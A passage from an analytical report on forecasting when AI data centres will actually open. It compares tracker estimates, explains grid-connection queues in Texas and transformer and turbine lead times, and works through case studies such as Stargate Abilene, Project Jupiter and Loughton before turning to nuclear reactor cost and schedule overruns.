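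Sightline's numbers drew two objections. The first was that its figure for the whole country was far too low, because satellite images showed that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. The second was that most of the capacity Sightline flagged belonged to early-stage projects that no careful analyst would have expected in 2026. One developer, Energy Abundance, had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW opening in 2026, but its website offered little beyond a contact button and satellite images showed no work at the campus location.

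The first objection is strong and would explain why Sightline's own figures are hard to reconcile with each other. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues also count as a success their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June that prediction matched the company's guidance, but the actual year-end figure is not yet known.

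SynMax and SemiAnalysis could both be right. SynMax compares projects with the dates companies give, while SemiAnalysis compares its new forecasts with its old ones. If SemiAnalysis never believed the companies' dates, 40% of projects could miss them without changing its forecast. SynMax's comparison is more relevant for judging a government's announced date.

All three firms have a commercial interest in their claims. Sightline reused its February estimate in March to launch a newsletter, SynMax's article ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, and SemiAnalysis sells a forecasting model that competes with both. Sightline and SynMax benefit if customers worry about delays, and SemiAnalysis benefits if customers distrust cheaper trackers. SynMax and SemiAnalysis also share their full project data only with subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of these claims.

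### How the denominator changes the answer

Much of the disagreement arises because each firm uses a different denominator. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that nearly 600 American projects, totalling over 30 GW, once had announced opening dates in 2026. By April, SynMax thought that about 200 projects, totalling about 10 GW, were likely to open that year. WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies found 24 GW planned for 2026, of which 12 GW was under construction in June.

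Suppose that 10 GW does open. The success rate then depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Capacity | Share that opens in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every project that once gave a 2026 date (SynMax) | over 30 GW | under 33% |
| Capacity still planned for 2026 in June (Jefferies) | 24 GW | 42% |
| Capacity under construction in June (Jefferies) | 12 GW | 83% |

The shares are rough because the 10 GW figure is one firm's forecast and two of the denominators come from another firm's count. A stricter denominator would raise the share further. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that projects with land, signed grid agreements and equipment on order are mostly on schedule.

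The announced total can also grow very quickly, because announcing a data centre costs little. Developers disclosed another 36 GW of American capacity in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). Careless tracking can further inflate the total for a given year. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas with its first 50 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that put the whole 1.2 GW in that year, so a delay to the first 50 MW would appear as a delay to all 1.2 GW.

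A forecaster should use the denominator that matches the plan's stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably three, of these: secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. If a ministry has announced a date and a capacity but has none of the three, its plan belongs in the table's top row. The bottom row would be far too optimistic for a plan until construction has begun.

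The same distinction explains how SynMax can report both widespread delays and faster construction. It studied 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median construction time was five months shorter than its older records implied. Large sites were built as quickly as small ones. But these times start when construction begins, and about two-thirds of the capacity that developers had once promised for 2026 was no longer expected that year.

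### What had happened by December

The forecasts are for the end of 2026, so nobody could fully score them in early December. A fair test of Sightline's forecast would check the status on December 31 of each of the roughly 140 projects on its February list. A total for new capacity would not be a reliable test, because the firms disagree even about past totals. Axios reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2025, while SynMax counted about 11 GW in the United States alone. Part of the gap may arise because Sightline tracks only projects announced since 2024, and many of the data centres that opened in 2025 must have been planned earlier.

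The two firms differ on whether construction is speeding up. Sightline expected the 2026 total to exceed 2025's despite the delays, while SynMax's likely total for 2026, about 10 GW, is slightly below its count for 2025.

Partial evidence suggests that a lot of capacity did open. The property firm CBRE put capacity in the main American markets at 6.9 GW at the end of 2024 (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, 2026) and 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, *CBRE*, 2026). If CBRE counted the same way both times, these markets grew by 4 GW in eighteen months, about 50% faster than in 2024. This is evidence against a collapse in construction, but it doesn't show what share of projects met their dates.

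CBRE also seems to agree with SemiAnalysis about where the risk lies. Its *Midyear Outlook* describes less risk to the supply of projects already under construction, while tenants who want space in new projects now have to look beyond 2028.

SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) gives an early warning of possible delays in later years. By June 2024, about half the projects that companies had originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land. In June 2026, many of the projects promised for the last quarter of 2027 had not. The same analysis found several projects running ahead of their public dates.

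### A table of delivered over expected capacity

Ansar and colleagues wrote their white paper for Oxford University's Smith School and Marex, a commodities broker. It contains what looks like exactly the record a forecaster needs, a comparison of expected and delivered capacity in four markets. But the rows compare unlike things:

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Ratio | What the figures measure |
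|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | Construction activity, against one year's growth |
| Five core European markets | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | A full year's forecast, against nine months' deliveries |
| Europe | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | Expected and delivered supply from different years |
| Asia-Pacific | about 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | Average yearly growth to 2030, against growth in 2024 |

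The North American row divides the capacity opened in a year by the capacity under construction. Developers don't expect to finish all of that construction within a year, as the paper gives 18 to 24 months as the time to build a data centre. If developers start projects at a steady rate and finish every one on time, the capacity opened each year is 50% of the capacity under construction for 24-month builds and 67% for 18-month builds. The reported 58% falls between the two, as one would expect with no delays.

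The row for the core European markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) is closer to a real test, but its data end in September. The 244 MW recorded by then is 70% of 350 MW, which is three-quarters of the annual forecast. This comparison assumes that projects open evenly through the year.

The wider European row seems to compare deliveries in 2024 with expectations for 2025. If so, it shows that CBRE expected 43% more new supply in 2025 than developers had delivered in 2024, and it does not measure delay.

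The expected figure for Asia-Pacific is 25 GW of projected growth divided evenly over about six years, but a growing market adds less capacity in the early years. Annual additions that started at 1.6 GW and rose by 38% a year would total 25 GW after six years, as projected. The two figures also come from different property firms.

Forecasts should therefore not use any of the four ratios as a delivery rate. The table also covers data centres of all kinds and mostly describes 2024. The university nevertheless announced the paper under the headline *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (Oxford Smith School, 2026). The paper cites Sightline for its claim that half of the projects due in 2026 may be late, so it adds no independent support for that claim. Marex, a broker, funds the research programme and employs one of the paper's three authors. Its clients have an interest in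 the paper's main commercial message, that markets for copper and electrical equipment may have priced in too much construction. The four ratios don't support that conclusion, though Marex's involvement is no reason to reject it.

### Epoch AI's satellite record

Epoch AI publishes its evidence for each site, which makes its record easier to check. By September 2026, its tracker covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*.

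Epoch AI dates the start of a project from visible land clearing or construction, using satellite images or local permits. It dates first operation from official documents, or from images of a finished building with its power and cooling equipment in place. By default, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there after 150 days, Epoch AI waits until it has evidence of it.

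Epoch also estimates how much power a building can use, partly from the cooling equipment on or beside it. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how many can run. The same equipment may remove twice or half as much heat as estimated, depending on fan speed. But Epoch's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had some other figure to compare.

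The dates also contain errors. High-resolution satellite images are sporadic, and clouds can hide a site in the lower-resolution images that arrive about every three days. In addition, some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power, while others use the word once the computing cluster is online.

A larger problem is that satellite images don't show how much of a data centre is running. Epoch AI had estimated that 0.6 GW was running by spring 2026 at Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses. On April 22, Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational. That corresponds to about 0.3 GW for the whole site including cooling, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) halved the estimate. Two more buildings had looked complete from outside but apparently weren't yet in full use. SynMax tries to avoid this mistake by flying drones with thermal cameras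 over some sites, since a running data centre gives off heat.

Epoch's capacity figure was off by a large amount, but its dates were off by only a little, since it now estimates that those two buildings were running by late May. An uncertainty of a few months in past completion dates is tolerable for a forecast made years ahead. The choice of sites matters more, because a tracker of the largest AI data centres will overrepresent rich, experienced builders, who are not typical of the companies that a country might hire for its first one.

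### Time to power by country

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated time to power in ten countries, using Epoch's data, other projects and research on national grids. Their estimates for a 100 MW data centre include 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

The American figure shows how much judgement goes into these numbers. The researchers started with 23 sites in Epoch's database and dropped three that had no start date. They sorted the rest by main source of power and averaged the time from start to first operation, which gave 13 months for on-site generation and 25 months for the grid. They then raised these to 18 and 30 months and averaged the two to get a national estimate of 24 months, instead of the 19 months that the unadjusted figures would have given.

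The researchers had good reasons for adding five months. Grid queues had grown since the earliest of these projects, and Epoch's data may over-represent unusually large and fast sites. Industry sources also suggested 12 to 18 months for on-site generation, and the researchers wanted to be cautious. But the five months is a judgement rather than a measured overrun, and it may well be too small. Some of the 20 sites hadn't opened yet, so the averages use projected dates for them. If those dates are optimistic, the estimate would be too short.

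The other national estimates are based on less evidence. The Emirati estimate depends largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and excludes the effects of the war in Iran, which the researchers think could add six months to a year. For the Indian grid, they relied mainly on two projects by the same operator. They describe their confidence as moderate to high for the United States and moderate to low everywhere else, and they are more confident in the ranking of the countries than in the estimates in months.

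A forecaster could misuse these figures by counting from the date a site is announced. In the main text, they run from project approval, when a developer has its permits and has confirmed its power supply, although the underlying dates are those of announcements and construction starts. A minister may announce a site long before it has either permits or power, and that entire wait would be in addition to the time given.

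Each national figure also averages projects that start on temporary gas turbines with projects that wait for the grid. This is why Britain's average is 34 months, even though a grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. A British project without its own power plant is likely to take longer than the average.

The estimates are rough medians for a major operator in a favourable part of each country, so they resemble a P50. The paper doesn't give enough information to calculate a P80.

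### Fast builds and late builds

The best-known fast build is xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which launched in August 2024 and, according to the company, took 122 days to build. xAI saved time by converting an existing warehouse. It also brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, which is why Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the project unrepresentative. A government that cites Colossus as proof that a national site can open in four months would need a suitable empty building and regulators willing to accept the same shortcuts.

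Meta took another shortcut in 2025 by installing chips in industrial tents while the permanent buildings were still under construction. SynMax calls one of these tent projects the fastest in its 2025 data. But Meta's eleven projects in the sample took longer on average than the industry's, so one fast site is a poor guide even to the same company's next project.

In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW at the cloud company Nebius's New Jersey site within four months, although it had never built a data centre in the United States. It used prefabricated parts, and the building's shell went up quickly. But some suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, after 10 to 11 months. DataOne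 had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running by then.

The overrun was 150–175% against the four-month plan, but the same account lists a target of 50 MW by September 2025, which would allow six months and reduce the overrun to 67–83%. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry. The project would therefore rank among the worst in the class by percentage overrun but among the best by duration. An uplift of 150% makes sense for a plan as aggressive as DataOne's but would be far too large for one that already allowed three years.

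Core Scientific's data centre project in Denton, Texas, fell behind partly because it agreed to build more than it had first planned. In late 2024 the company, which was preparing several sites for CoreWeave, promised to begin delivering capacity by the end of June 2025. It then agreed to expand Denton by 70 MW, which complicated the permits, and set a new target of 250 MW across its CoreWeave sites by the end of that year. Bad weather, construction problems and a redesign for Nvidia's newer chips followed. At the end of October several buildings at Denton still had no cooling equipment, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the 250 MW would be late.

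Stargate Abilene has the most detailed public timeline. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the developer Crusoe's site grew as follows, counting from the start of land clearing at the end of May 2024:

| Milestone | Date | Months from start | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building fully operational | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| Two buildings | December 2025 | 19 | 206 MW |
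| Four buildings | May 2026 (estimated) | 24 | 412 MW |
| Six buildings | September 2026 | 27 | 618 MW |
| All eight buildings | November 2026 (estimated) | 29 | 824 MW |

On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, but he gave no date for the other two. Epoch estimates that the last two were running by November 1, because in March the eighth building looked much as the third had seven months before it opened. This is a sensible guess, but it is a reference-class forecast based on a single case, so the last 206 MW is less certain than the rest.

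Abilene's timeline is quick by ordinary standards for a site of about 1.2 GW, but its "time to power" could mean three different periods. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 13 months for energising the first phase, while a fully working building took 16 months and the whole site takes 29. After 16 months, only an eighth of the capacity was available. If a minister promises "1 GW" and cites Abilene as a precedent, the relevant figure is 29 months, which excludes any planning done before the land was cleared.

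### When pessimists were wrong about Stargate

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced in January 2025, promising to spend $500 billion by 2029. By mid-2025, news reports described a much smaller aim of building a single small data centre by the end of the year.

Ansar and colleagues still used this as an example in April 2026, under the heading "Outright cancellations". They cited a Reuters article about Oracle and OpenAI expanding Stargate by 4.5 GW. The day after their paper came out, Epoch AI updated its Stargate survey and found development under way at all seven American sites, which together had more than 9 GW of planned capacity.

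The reports of mid-2025 were partly right. At the end of that year Stargate had only one working site in the United States, though it was a sizeable one, with two buildings and over 200 MW. But it was a mistake to treat a slow first year as the end of the programme. Large construction programmes produce little in their first year even when they go well, because nearly all the work at that stage is on land, permits and foundations. A lack of output in the first year is therefore much weaker evidence of failure than a lack of output in the third.

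The count of "seven active sites" can also mislead, by overstating progress. In April only Abilene was running, with about 3% of the planned total capacity. At two other Texas sites, workers were putting the roof on the first building, and three sites were at the foundation stage. At the Ohio site, workers had cleared some land, but Epoch could see no large data centre under construction. All seven counted as active despite these differences, though a few months earlier they would all have counted as "not delivered".

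Cancellations can also mislead forecasters. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW after disputes about financing and changes in its own demand forecasts, according to Powerstack's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES*. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site with the same developer, so construction could go ahead for another customer. The cancellation should therefore count as a loss in a forecast of OpenAI's computing power, but not in one of American capacity.

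Stargate's other six sites will be a harder test. In April, Epoch expected five of them to be complete by the end of 2028. By June, Knuhtsen and colleagues had moved the expected date of first power at one of them, Project Jupiter in New Mexico, to 2029.

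## Grid connections and on-site generation

Project Jupiter's expected opening moved to 2029 because its developers could not get gas to its power plant. A developer with land, money and chips can wait years for electricity whether the site connects to the grid or generates its own power, though the length of the wait depends on which option the developer chooses.

### How a large site gets connected

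Connecting a large data centre to the grid takes roughly six steps. The examples from Texas concern ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which operates most of the state's grid.

1. Application. The developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. Applying costs little, so queues grow quickly.
2. Study. Engineers model whether the existing lines can carry the load and how the grid would cope if the site suddenly switched off. In Texas, a new project could invalidate the studies of every unconnected project in the same area. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, told state senators that repeated studies could add years.
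3. Offer. The utility or grid operator states how much power the site can have, from which year, and what the developer must pay. ERCOT's first joint study of many projects will allot power for each year from 2028 to 2032, so a project that depends on an allotment shouldn't expect power in 2027.
4. Network reinforcement. The utility builds or upgrades the lines and substations that will feed the site. New lines need routes and permits of their own.
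5. Site substation. Transformers reduce the voltage to a level the site can use. Ansar and colleagues report that some finished data halls have stood idle for months waiting for them.
6. Energisation. The operator makes a last check that the site won't destabilise the grid, then lets it draw power.

The total wait varies widely by place. In Northern Virginia, the largest American data center market, it grew from two years to as many as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking connection requests.

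Ansar and colleagues give only second-hand figures for Britain and Ireland. Parts of West London had no grid capacity for new large connections until 2035, and Dublin had a de facto halt on them from 2021 to 2025. These figures describe some of the worst places, not national averages. But data centres cluster near big cities, so a national plan may well choose such a place.

Ansar and colleagues cite a widely used American average of more than four years from connection request to operation. This figure is easy to misapply to data centres because the underlying research covers power plants that would sell electricity to the grid. Data centres draw power from the grid and have separate queues.

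### Waiting for transformers and turbines

Power transformers used to take weeks to obtain and now take two to three years, according to Ansar and colleagues. Knuhtsen and colleagues found in June 2026 that suppliers were quoting three to five years for just one transformer part, a bushing for the device that adjusts the voltage. Several of the largest manufacturers had filled their order books for three to four years. New factories will shorten these waits only slowly. For example, Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

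Long lead times delay a project only if the developer orders late. Large cloud companies now order transformers while they are still planning a site, and buyers pay deposits to hold their places in the queue. A government that waits for final approval before ordering will join the back of that queue. If it orders in January 2027 and delivery takes two to three years, the transformers will arrive between January 2029 and January 2030. A plan for "1 GW by 2028" is therefore already doubtful if nobody has ordered the transformers.

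Gas turbines can take even longer. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from one turbine to drive another. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for their turbines, and says the three main manufacturers do not plan to expand production much. Developers have turned to smaller machines, including fuel cells, ship engines and turbines derived from jet engines. Crusoe, which built Stargate Abilene, ordered 10 jet-derived turbines in December 2024 and 19 more six months later. The waits for those machines also grew as other developers did the same.

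### Why the queue is a poor forecast

In late March 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 410 GW of requests from large users, 87% of it for data centres. The Texas grid's record demand is 85.5 GW. The surge in requests, which Latitude Media had described a few months earlier in *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, continued into the summer.

Most of these requests were at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's breakdown for April, when the total was 446 GW:

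| Stage | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not yet running | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

Some applicants for grid connections have no financing or customer and hope to sell the site once it has power. Others intend to build but apply in several places and choose whichever site gets a connection first. If a company applies for 1 GW at each of four sites and intends to build one, it will not use three-quarters of the capacity it requested, even if everything goes to plan.

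Duplicates are hard to count because utilities often know little about who is behind a request. Interconnection.fyi, a website that tracks the queues for power plants, found five battery projects of 1.3 GW each in the Pacific Northwest that joined the queue on the same day in 2023 and all withdrew in 2026. Two had asked to connect at the same substation, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a single developer had submitted several versions of one project.

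Connection requests that never become projects also delay real projects and distort official forecasts. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, the state designed its process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025 alone. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, more than four times the record.

Most requests in the table are too recent to have finished, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that only 1.3% succeed. A proper success rate would be the share of all requests from one early year that eventually connected. Interconnection.fyi gives a partial example for power plants, in which one group of 2024 applications in the central United States had lost 63% of its capacity before the second phase of study.

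ERCOT considered discounting connection requests in its own forecasts according to how many earlier computing projects had started drawing power when expected, which is effectively a reference-class forecast. It instead recommended counting only the projects that qualified for its joint study. That removes the weakest requests, but qualified projects can still be late or fail, so it would be better to apply the discount to them as well.

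### What happened when Texas began to charge

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, introduced a minimum study fee of $100,000 and required developers to show that they control their site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings then began to slow. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) records a slight fall in the queue in February and early March 2026, after some cancellations.

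But the queue then grew from 410 GW in late March to 474 GW in June, so the law didn't shrink it, though it may have changed the mix of applicants. The $100,000 fee is probably too small to matter. It is about two millionths of the cost of a 1 GW site, at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt.

Stricter requirements came with the joint study, which ERCOT calls Batch Zero. To enter, a project needed a qualifying earlier study and a computer model of how its equipment behaves when the grid's voltage is disturbed. ERCOT allowed no extensions past July 10. Vegas's July *ERCOT Update* (2026) gives the preliminary result:

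| Result | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |
| No computer model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Eligible | 326 | about 205 GW |

The two requirements excluded about 59% of the capacity. Developers can still apply for the next batch, which ERCOT plans to launch around June 2027, so exclusion doesn't mean they cancelled their projects. The remaining 205 GW is still more than twice the state's record demand, so it is not a forecast either.

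Developers in Batch Zero also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. That is about 0.1% of the cost of building one, but it is a lot of money for a landowner with no financing. The analytics firm Enverus expected only 55 projects, totalling 21.7 GW, to be in the batch. That estimate may be too low, because one utility, AEP Texas, reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 that meets the law's requirements. AEP warns, however, that the timing depends on available resources.

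ERCOT could not finish sorting the projects on schedule. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data centre connections until officials had checked the projects' ownership, public subsidies, and use of power and water. ERCOT sent out conditional classifications on September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), but the audit continued. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that ERCOT aimed to file its findings by December 10 and said it would miss the April 2027 deadline for the joint study.

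The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more than eight times the large load running in Texas in April, so most of it can't have been close to opening. The audit immediately affected 17 projects, mostly data centres, that had passed every earlier check and expected to connect in 2026. They would eventually draw 6.6 GW.

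In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that moratoriums did not threaten the industry, because the ones they examined covered places with almost no data centres. Seven weeks later, a governor's order stopped connections in one of the largest markets. Their argument was sound for the local bans and state bills they examined, but those cases did not include an order from a governor. Such an order delays every project in a state at once, so a government that spreads its plan over five sites on one grid has less protection against delay than the number of sites suggests.

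### Loughton

The British government has promised faster grid connections in areas called AI Growth Zones. Ansar and colleagues expect such reforms to shorten waits by 2027 or 2028, but warn that the backlog is large. A forecaster should give the promise little weight until some zones have connected data centres faster than other places have.

A much smaller project shows how badly a British project's schedule can slip. The British company Nscale's plan for an AI data centre in Loughton, Essex, became public in September 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to England. Nscale would build and own the site, and Microsoft would be the main customer. It would have 23,040 Nvidia chips and 50 MW of computing, expandable to 90 MW. It was due to open in early 2027 (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*).

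A year after the announcement, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the Loughton site might not have enough power until the next decade. Microsoft withdrew in October. Nscale blamed a London-wide grid problem and said it remained committed to the site and was looking for other power sources.

Even if the grid delivers power to Loughton in January 2030, the wait from announcement will be 52 months, about three times the planned 16 to 18. The project had a well-known customer and a specific number of chips, but these did not make up for the missing grid connection. Loughton needs only a twentieth of the power of a 1 GW national site.

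Microsoft's departure also shows that delay and cancellation are linked. A customer that needs chips in 2027 has little reason to wait until 2030, so a long delay raises the chance that the project never opens. A forecaster who assumes the two risks are independent will underestimate the chance that a long-delayed project is cancelled.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle and the developer STACK planned to run Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, off the grid. The public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues used permit filings to trace what happened next.

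The first obstacle was air pollution. In November 2025 the developers applied to run two separate gas plants. They asked for nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, just below the 250 tons at which a plant counts as a major source and needs a much more demanding permit. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and considered the limits too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July.

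The developers hadn't settled on their equipment either. The application for one plant listed 34 turbines of two different makes, "depending on availability for purchase". On April 27 they withdrew both applications and proposed fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. These make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit only about 37 tons a year. But Cleanview notes that they had mostly powered commercial sites of a few megawatts, while Jupiter would need 2.45 GW of them.

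The fuel cells still needed gas, and that depended on a pipeline nobody had built. The contract with the pipeline company, Transwestern, set a start date of August 15, 2026. Transwestern applied in January for a fast-track federal permit, and the application failed in stages:

- On March 20, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land.
- On April 13, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern had 30 days to fix this and didn't.
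- On May 15, the commission opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied that no workable alternative exists.

Oracle nevertheless told investors on June 10 that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. Regulators could move faster, but 2029 is more credible because Oracle's date depends on a pipeline that has neither a permit nor an agreed route. If first power does come in 2029, a project that allowed about a year from the start of construction will take more than three.

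The switch to fuel cells removed the air permit as an obstacle but left the date unchanged, because the pipeline would have delayed the turbines too. Someone following only the permit might have mistaken the switch for progress. When several requirements run in parallel, a forecaster should work out which is likely to finish last and whether a piece of good news affects it.

### On-site power compared with the grid

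On-site generation is usually faster than a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it saves about a year in the United States. In Texas, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's connection process. Enverus counted 23 Texas projects, totalling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the queue by generating their own power.

On-site generation has a smaller speed advantage than it appears to for very large sites. Cleanview compares Abilene, which built its own gas plant, with a grid-powered data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Construction began at about the same time at both sites, and in March 2026 New Carlisle passed 1 GW, five times Abilene's capacity at that point. This is only one pair of sites, and measuring from the start of construction makes grid power look faster than it is, because Amazon had presumably arranged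 much of its power before then. A new applicant would have to add the time needed to get a grid connection.

On-site power also costs more to build. Cleanview puts a typical data centre building without chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive puts his company's data centres, including the gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, roughly $8–10 billion more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay scales up to $5.5 billion a year for a 1 GW site, so on-site power is worth the extra cost if it saves at least 18 to 22 months. That is longer than the 12-month average saving but far shorter than the wait in Northern Virginia.

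This calculation is rough and somewhat unfair to on-site power. A grid customer also pays for power plants, but through its electricity bills rather than up front. The owner of an on-site gas plant buys fuel instead of grid electricity, and can still use or sell the plant when a grid connection arrives.

Sites that generate their own power can fail in ways that grid-connected ones don't:

- Permits. The developer of Nebius's New Jersey data centre has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 MW of ship engines. If it has to apply for a major permit, that would take years.
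- Fuel. A gas plant needs a pipeline with spare capacity, and Jupiter shows what happens without one.
- Reliability. A grid can draw on many other plants when one fails. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.
- Fluctuating demand. The power that AI chips use can rise and fall sharply, and a small private system has to absorb this alone.

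Large computing sites may disconnect from the grid to protect their equipment when the voltage dips. ERCOT found that four groups of large users could cut more than 3.2 GW of demand at once. It is drafting stricter rules on how sites must behave during voltage dips, which will give developers more to prove before they connect.

Some sites start with on-site gas generation and connect to the grid later. Texas also offers a connection route for customers who let ERCOT cut their supply when local lines are overloaded. These arrangements can let the first building open years earlier, but may not do the same for the whole site.

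### Which record fits which power source

A forecaster should choose the reference class by what the site still needs before it can have power, not only by whether the plan is labelled "grid-connected" or "self-powered".

| Power source | Reference class | Measure from |
|---|---|---|
| Live grid connection, or a signed one that needs no new lines | Completed AI data centres | Start of construction |
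| Signed grid connection that needs new lines or substations | Large connections in the same region | Signing |
| Grid application without a completed study | All applications from an earlier year, including withdrawn ones | Application |
| On-site plant with equipment ordered, permits granted and fuel available | Data centres that opened with on-site power | Start of construction |
| On-site plant that needs a new pipeline or a major air permit | Pipelines and power plants | Permit application |
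| New reactor | Reactors | Decision to build |

Loughton belonged in the second or third row from the start, and Jupiter in the fifth. Both original dates would have looked ambitious but possible when compared with ordinary data centre construction. For sites in the third row, the chance of ever connecting matters more than any single date. A plan that doesn't name a power source also belongs in the third row, even if nobody has applied for anything yet.

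## Nuclear reactors

A plan that relies on a new reactor belongs in the reference class of nuclear plants, which have the worst record of any type of power plant. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, nuclear plants cost 120% more than budgeted on average and took 65% longer than planned. But "nuclear-powered AI" can mean anything from reopening a plant that closed in 2022 to building a design that nobody has run commercially, and these need different forecasts.

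### How far reactors overrun

In an annex published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, Oxford Global Projects analysed 202 new reactors and sorted them by how they use water to cool the core. Pressurised water reactors, the most common type, keep the water liquid. Boiling water reactors let it turn to steam, and heavy water reactors use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen.

| Reactor type | Mean cost overrun | Median cost overrun | Mean delay | Median delay | Projects (cost, time) |
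|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | 95% | 47% | 61% | 40% | 128, 121 |
| Boiling water | 179% | 119% | 63% | 40% | 46, 46 |
| Pressurised heavy water | 160% | 115% | 125% | 142% | 19, 11 |

The means, weighted by the number of projects, are 121% for cost and 65% for time, so the book's figures almost certainly come from this dataset. The dataset measures from the final investment decision, not from an earlier announcement, and excludes inflation.

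The distribution of overruns has a fat tail. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces the book's figures, which show that 55% of nuclear projects overran by at least 50%, and that those projects averaged overruns of 204%. Since the overall mean is 120%, the other 45% must have averaged only about 17%.

The other large dataset comes from *Beyond economies of scale*, a 2025 paper in *Energy Research & Social Science* by Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues at Boston University. It covers 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. Nuclear plants overran their construction budgets by 102.5% on average and, as pv magazine reports, opened 35 months late.

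The gap between 120% and 102.5% is not surprising with such a fat tail. Dropping nine plants with overruns of 500% from a set of 200 would lower a mean of 120% to about 102%. The mix of countries also affects the mean. Oxford Global Projects found significant cost differences between regions and suggested leaving American plants out of a general cost forecast. American plants begun after 1970 overran by 241% on average, even without interest.

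The two records are also less independent than they look. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 401 projects, including 39 solar plants and 50 transmission lines. The Muskrat Falls report has the same number of each, with the same mean overruns. Flyvbjerg's group presumably included some of Sovacool's data, and the reactors may overlap as well.

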